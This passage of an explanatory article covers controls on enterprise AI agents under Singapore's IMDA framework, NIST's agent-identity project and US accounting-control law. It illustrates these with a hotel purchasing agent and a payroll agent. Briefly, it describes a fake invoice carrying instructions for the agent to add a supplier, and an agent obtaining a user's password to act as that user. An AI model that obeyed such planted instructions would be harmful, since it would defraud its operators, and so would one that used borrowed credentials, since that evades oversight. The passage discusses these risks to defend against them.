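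The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own entry. Otherwise, a fraudster could send it a fake invoice with instructions to add a 13th supplier. Dayos, an automation company whose system IMDA describes, uses a similar restriction for its IT support agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions.

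IMDA recommends testing restrictions by attempting forbidden actions before the agent starts work. The hotel could try to order from an unlisted supplier, place a S$2,001 order without approval and spend past the monthly cap. A test like this might have shown that Knight Capital's limit was not connected.

Once the agent is running, IMDA advises the company to track how often approvers reject or change requests and how long they take to decide. If the finance manager approved 50 orders in a row after four seconds each, the hotel would have reason to investigate.

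### A payroll agent with a ceiling

One of IMDA's examples is a payroll agent that already works under a spending limit. It belongs to Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, and works as follows:

1. Before each monthly payroll, the human resources director issues a credential for that month. It specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expense claims are allowed and the maximum total bank transfer. The maximum is the total of base salaries plus a buffer.
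2. The agent runs the payroll using reference codes for employees. Their salaries and bank details stay in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of computer hardware that the agent can't read.
3. The protected hardware checks each of the agent's actions against the credential and blocks any that go beyond it.
4. A tamper-proof log records every step, including the blocked actions.

If base salaries came to $500,000 and the buffer was 5%, the ceiling would be $525,000. This would stop the agent from paying everyone twice. But it would allow $20,000 of false expense claims if each claim looked valid under the rules. A smaller buffer would block more errors, but it could delay the payroll in a month with many genuine claims.

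Keeping bank details away from the agent prevents it from leaking them, but doesn't ensure that it pays the right amounts. IMDA gives no figures for how often the system has blocked bad payments, or good ones by mistake. Terminal 3 sells data privacy technology, so it has an interest in making the system look good. The example is better evidence that a company can build these controls than that the controls work reliably.

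### Agents from outside suppliers

A hotel would probably buy its purchasing agent from a software company, so the hotel would have limited visibility into the agent and limited control over it. IMDA advises companies to settle in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. They should also ask for a separate identity token for each agent, narrowly limited access keys and logs of what the agent does. If the supplier can't provide these, the company should consider another product or give the agent a less sensitive task.

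The contract should also require the supplier to tell the hotel when it switches the agent to a new model, because the hotel can't review a change it doesn't know about. IMDA suggests that a new model may justify a full review, while a small change to the agent's instructions may need only a light one. The agent could keep its ID and register entry during the review.

Some agents come built into software that a company already uses. The drug company MSD restricts these agents to their supplier's own product by default. Under that rule, an agent in the hotel's accounting software couldn't place orders through the hotel's purchasing system.

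### What gives voluntary guidance force

The hotel wouldn't face a fine simply for ignoring IMDA's framework, but other companies can make parts of it binding. If the software supplier agrees in its contract to log every order and doesn't, the hotel can sue. An insurer could ask whether each agent has an owner and a cap before covering losses from mistaken payments, and the hotel might lose its cover if it answers falsely. Auditors may want to trace a payment to someone with the authority to make it, which is difficult if the agent and three employees share a login.

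The hotel also has a financial reason to limit its agent, because it may have to honour contracts the agent makes by mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing them. Those programs followed fixed rules, and a court might treat an AI agent differently, but the hotel couldn't assume that a supplier would have to take back 360 unwanted towels.

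Courts may also use voluntary guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care. An American case from 1932, *The T.J. Hooper*, shows that a company can be negligent even if it breaks no specific safety rule. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held these owners liable. Someone who lost money because of an AI agent could argue that a careful company would have followed IMDA's advice. But IMDA often asks companies only to "consider" a measure, so the company could reply that it had considered a cap and had good reasons not to use one.

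US federal law already requires public companies to do part of this. Since 1977, they have had to maintain accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and outside auditors must check them at larger companies. These duties apply whether a person or an agent makes the payment.

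In a 2018 report on nine companies, the SEC considered how the 1977 law applies when a company is deceived. Employees of the nine had sent criminals nearly $100 million after receiving emails that appeared to come from executives or suppliers. One company made 14 payments totalling more than $45 million. The SEC didn't charge any of the companies, but it warned companies to consider such fraud when designing their controls. A company whose agent paid fake invoices could face similar questions, and a payee list and a record of approvals would help it answer them.

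The law doesn't specifically require an agent ID or a spending cap, and reasonable assurance doesn't mean preventing every loss. In 2024 a federal judge rejected the SEC's attempt to apply the accounting-control rule to cybersecurity at the software company SolarWinds. A missing payment approval is therefore more likely to break the rule than a poorly protected agent key.

### NIST's project on agent identity

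The US standards institute, NIST, is developing its own guidance through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). It began in February with a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which mostly asked questions. These included whether an agent's identifying details should be permanent or last only for one task, how a company can limit an agent's permissions if it can't fully predict what the agent will need to do, and how it can link the agent's identity to the person who approves its actions.

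Booth and colleagues limited the project to agents inside organisations, which have more control over their own agents and systems. They left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, so the project won't initially help a shop recognise an agent like Comet. The project is meant to produce a practice guide based on a working example that NIST builds with commercially available technology.

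The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference talk in November. The demonstration was still at the planning stage then. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" is the US administration's new term for AI, short for "super intelligence".)

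In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* took a position close to IMDA's, recommending that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system operating them. NIST also warned against long-lived access keys, because anyone who obtains one can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in files and logs. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Booth (2026) published a second post on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in October.

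The August post describes another way for an agent to get an employee's login. Some agents can ask their users for more information during a task. If an agent asks for a password and the user provides it, the agent can then act as that user, even if the company has given it its own ID. The hotel could reduce this risk by requiring employees to log in with something they can't type into a chat, such as a physical security key.

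| | Who it applies to | What it asks for | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents in Singapore | An ID and an accountable party for each agent, limits, approval points and logs | Nobody directly |
| NIST's project | Organisations that choose to use its guidance | So far, comments and basic security practices, with a practice guide planned | Nobody directly |
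| US accounting-control law | Public companies in the US | Reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation | The SEC |

*AI Identity* found that most organisations don't yet give agents their own identities, although both IMDA and NIST recommend it. NIST thinks consumers will keep sharing their logins with agents unless the secure method is also easy. The same probably applies to employees. If the hotel's IT department takes two weeks to register an agent, and an employee can give it her own password in a minute, the register will miss many agents.
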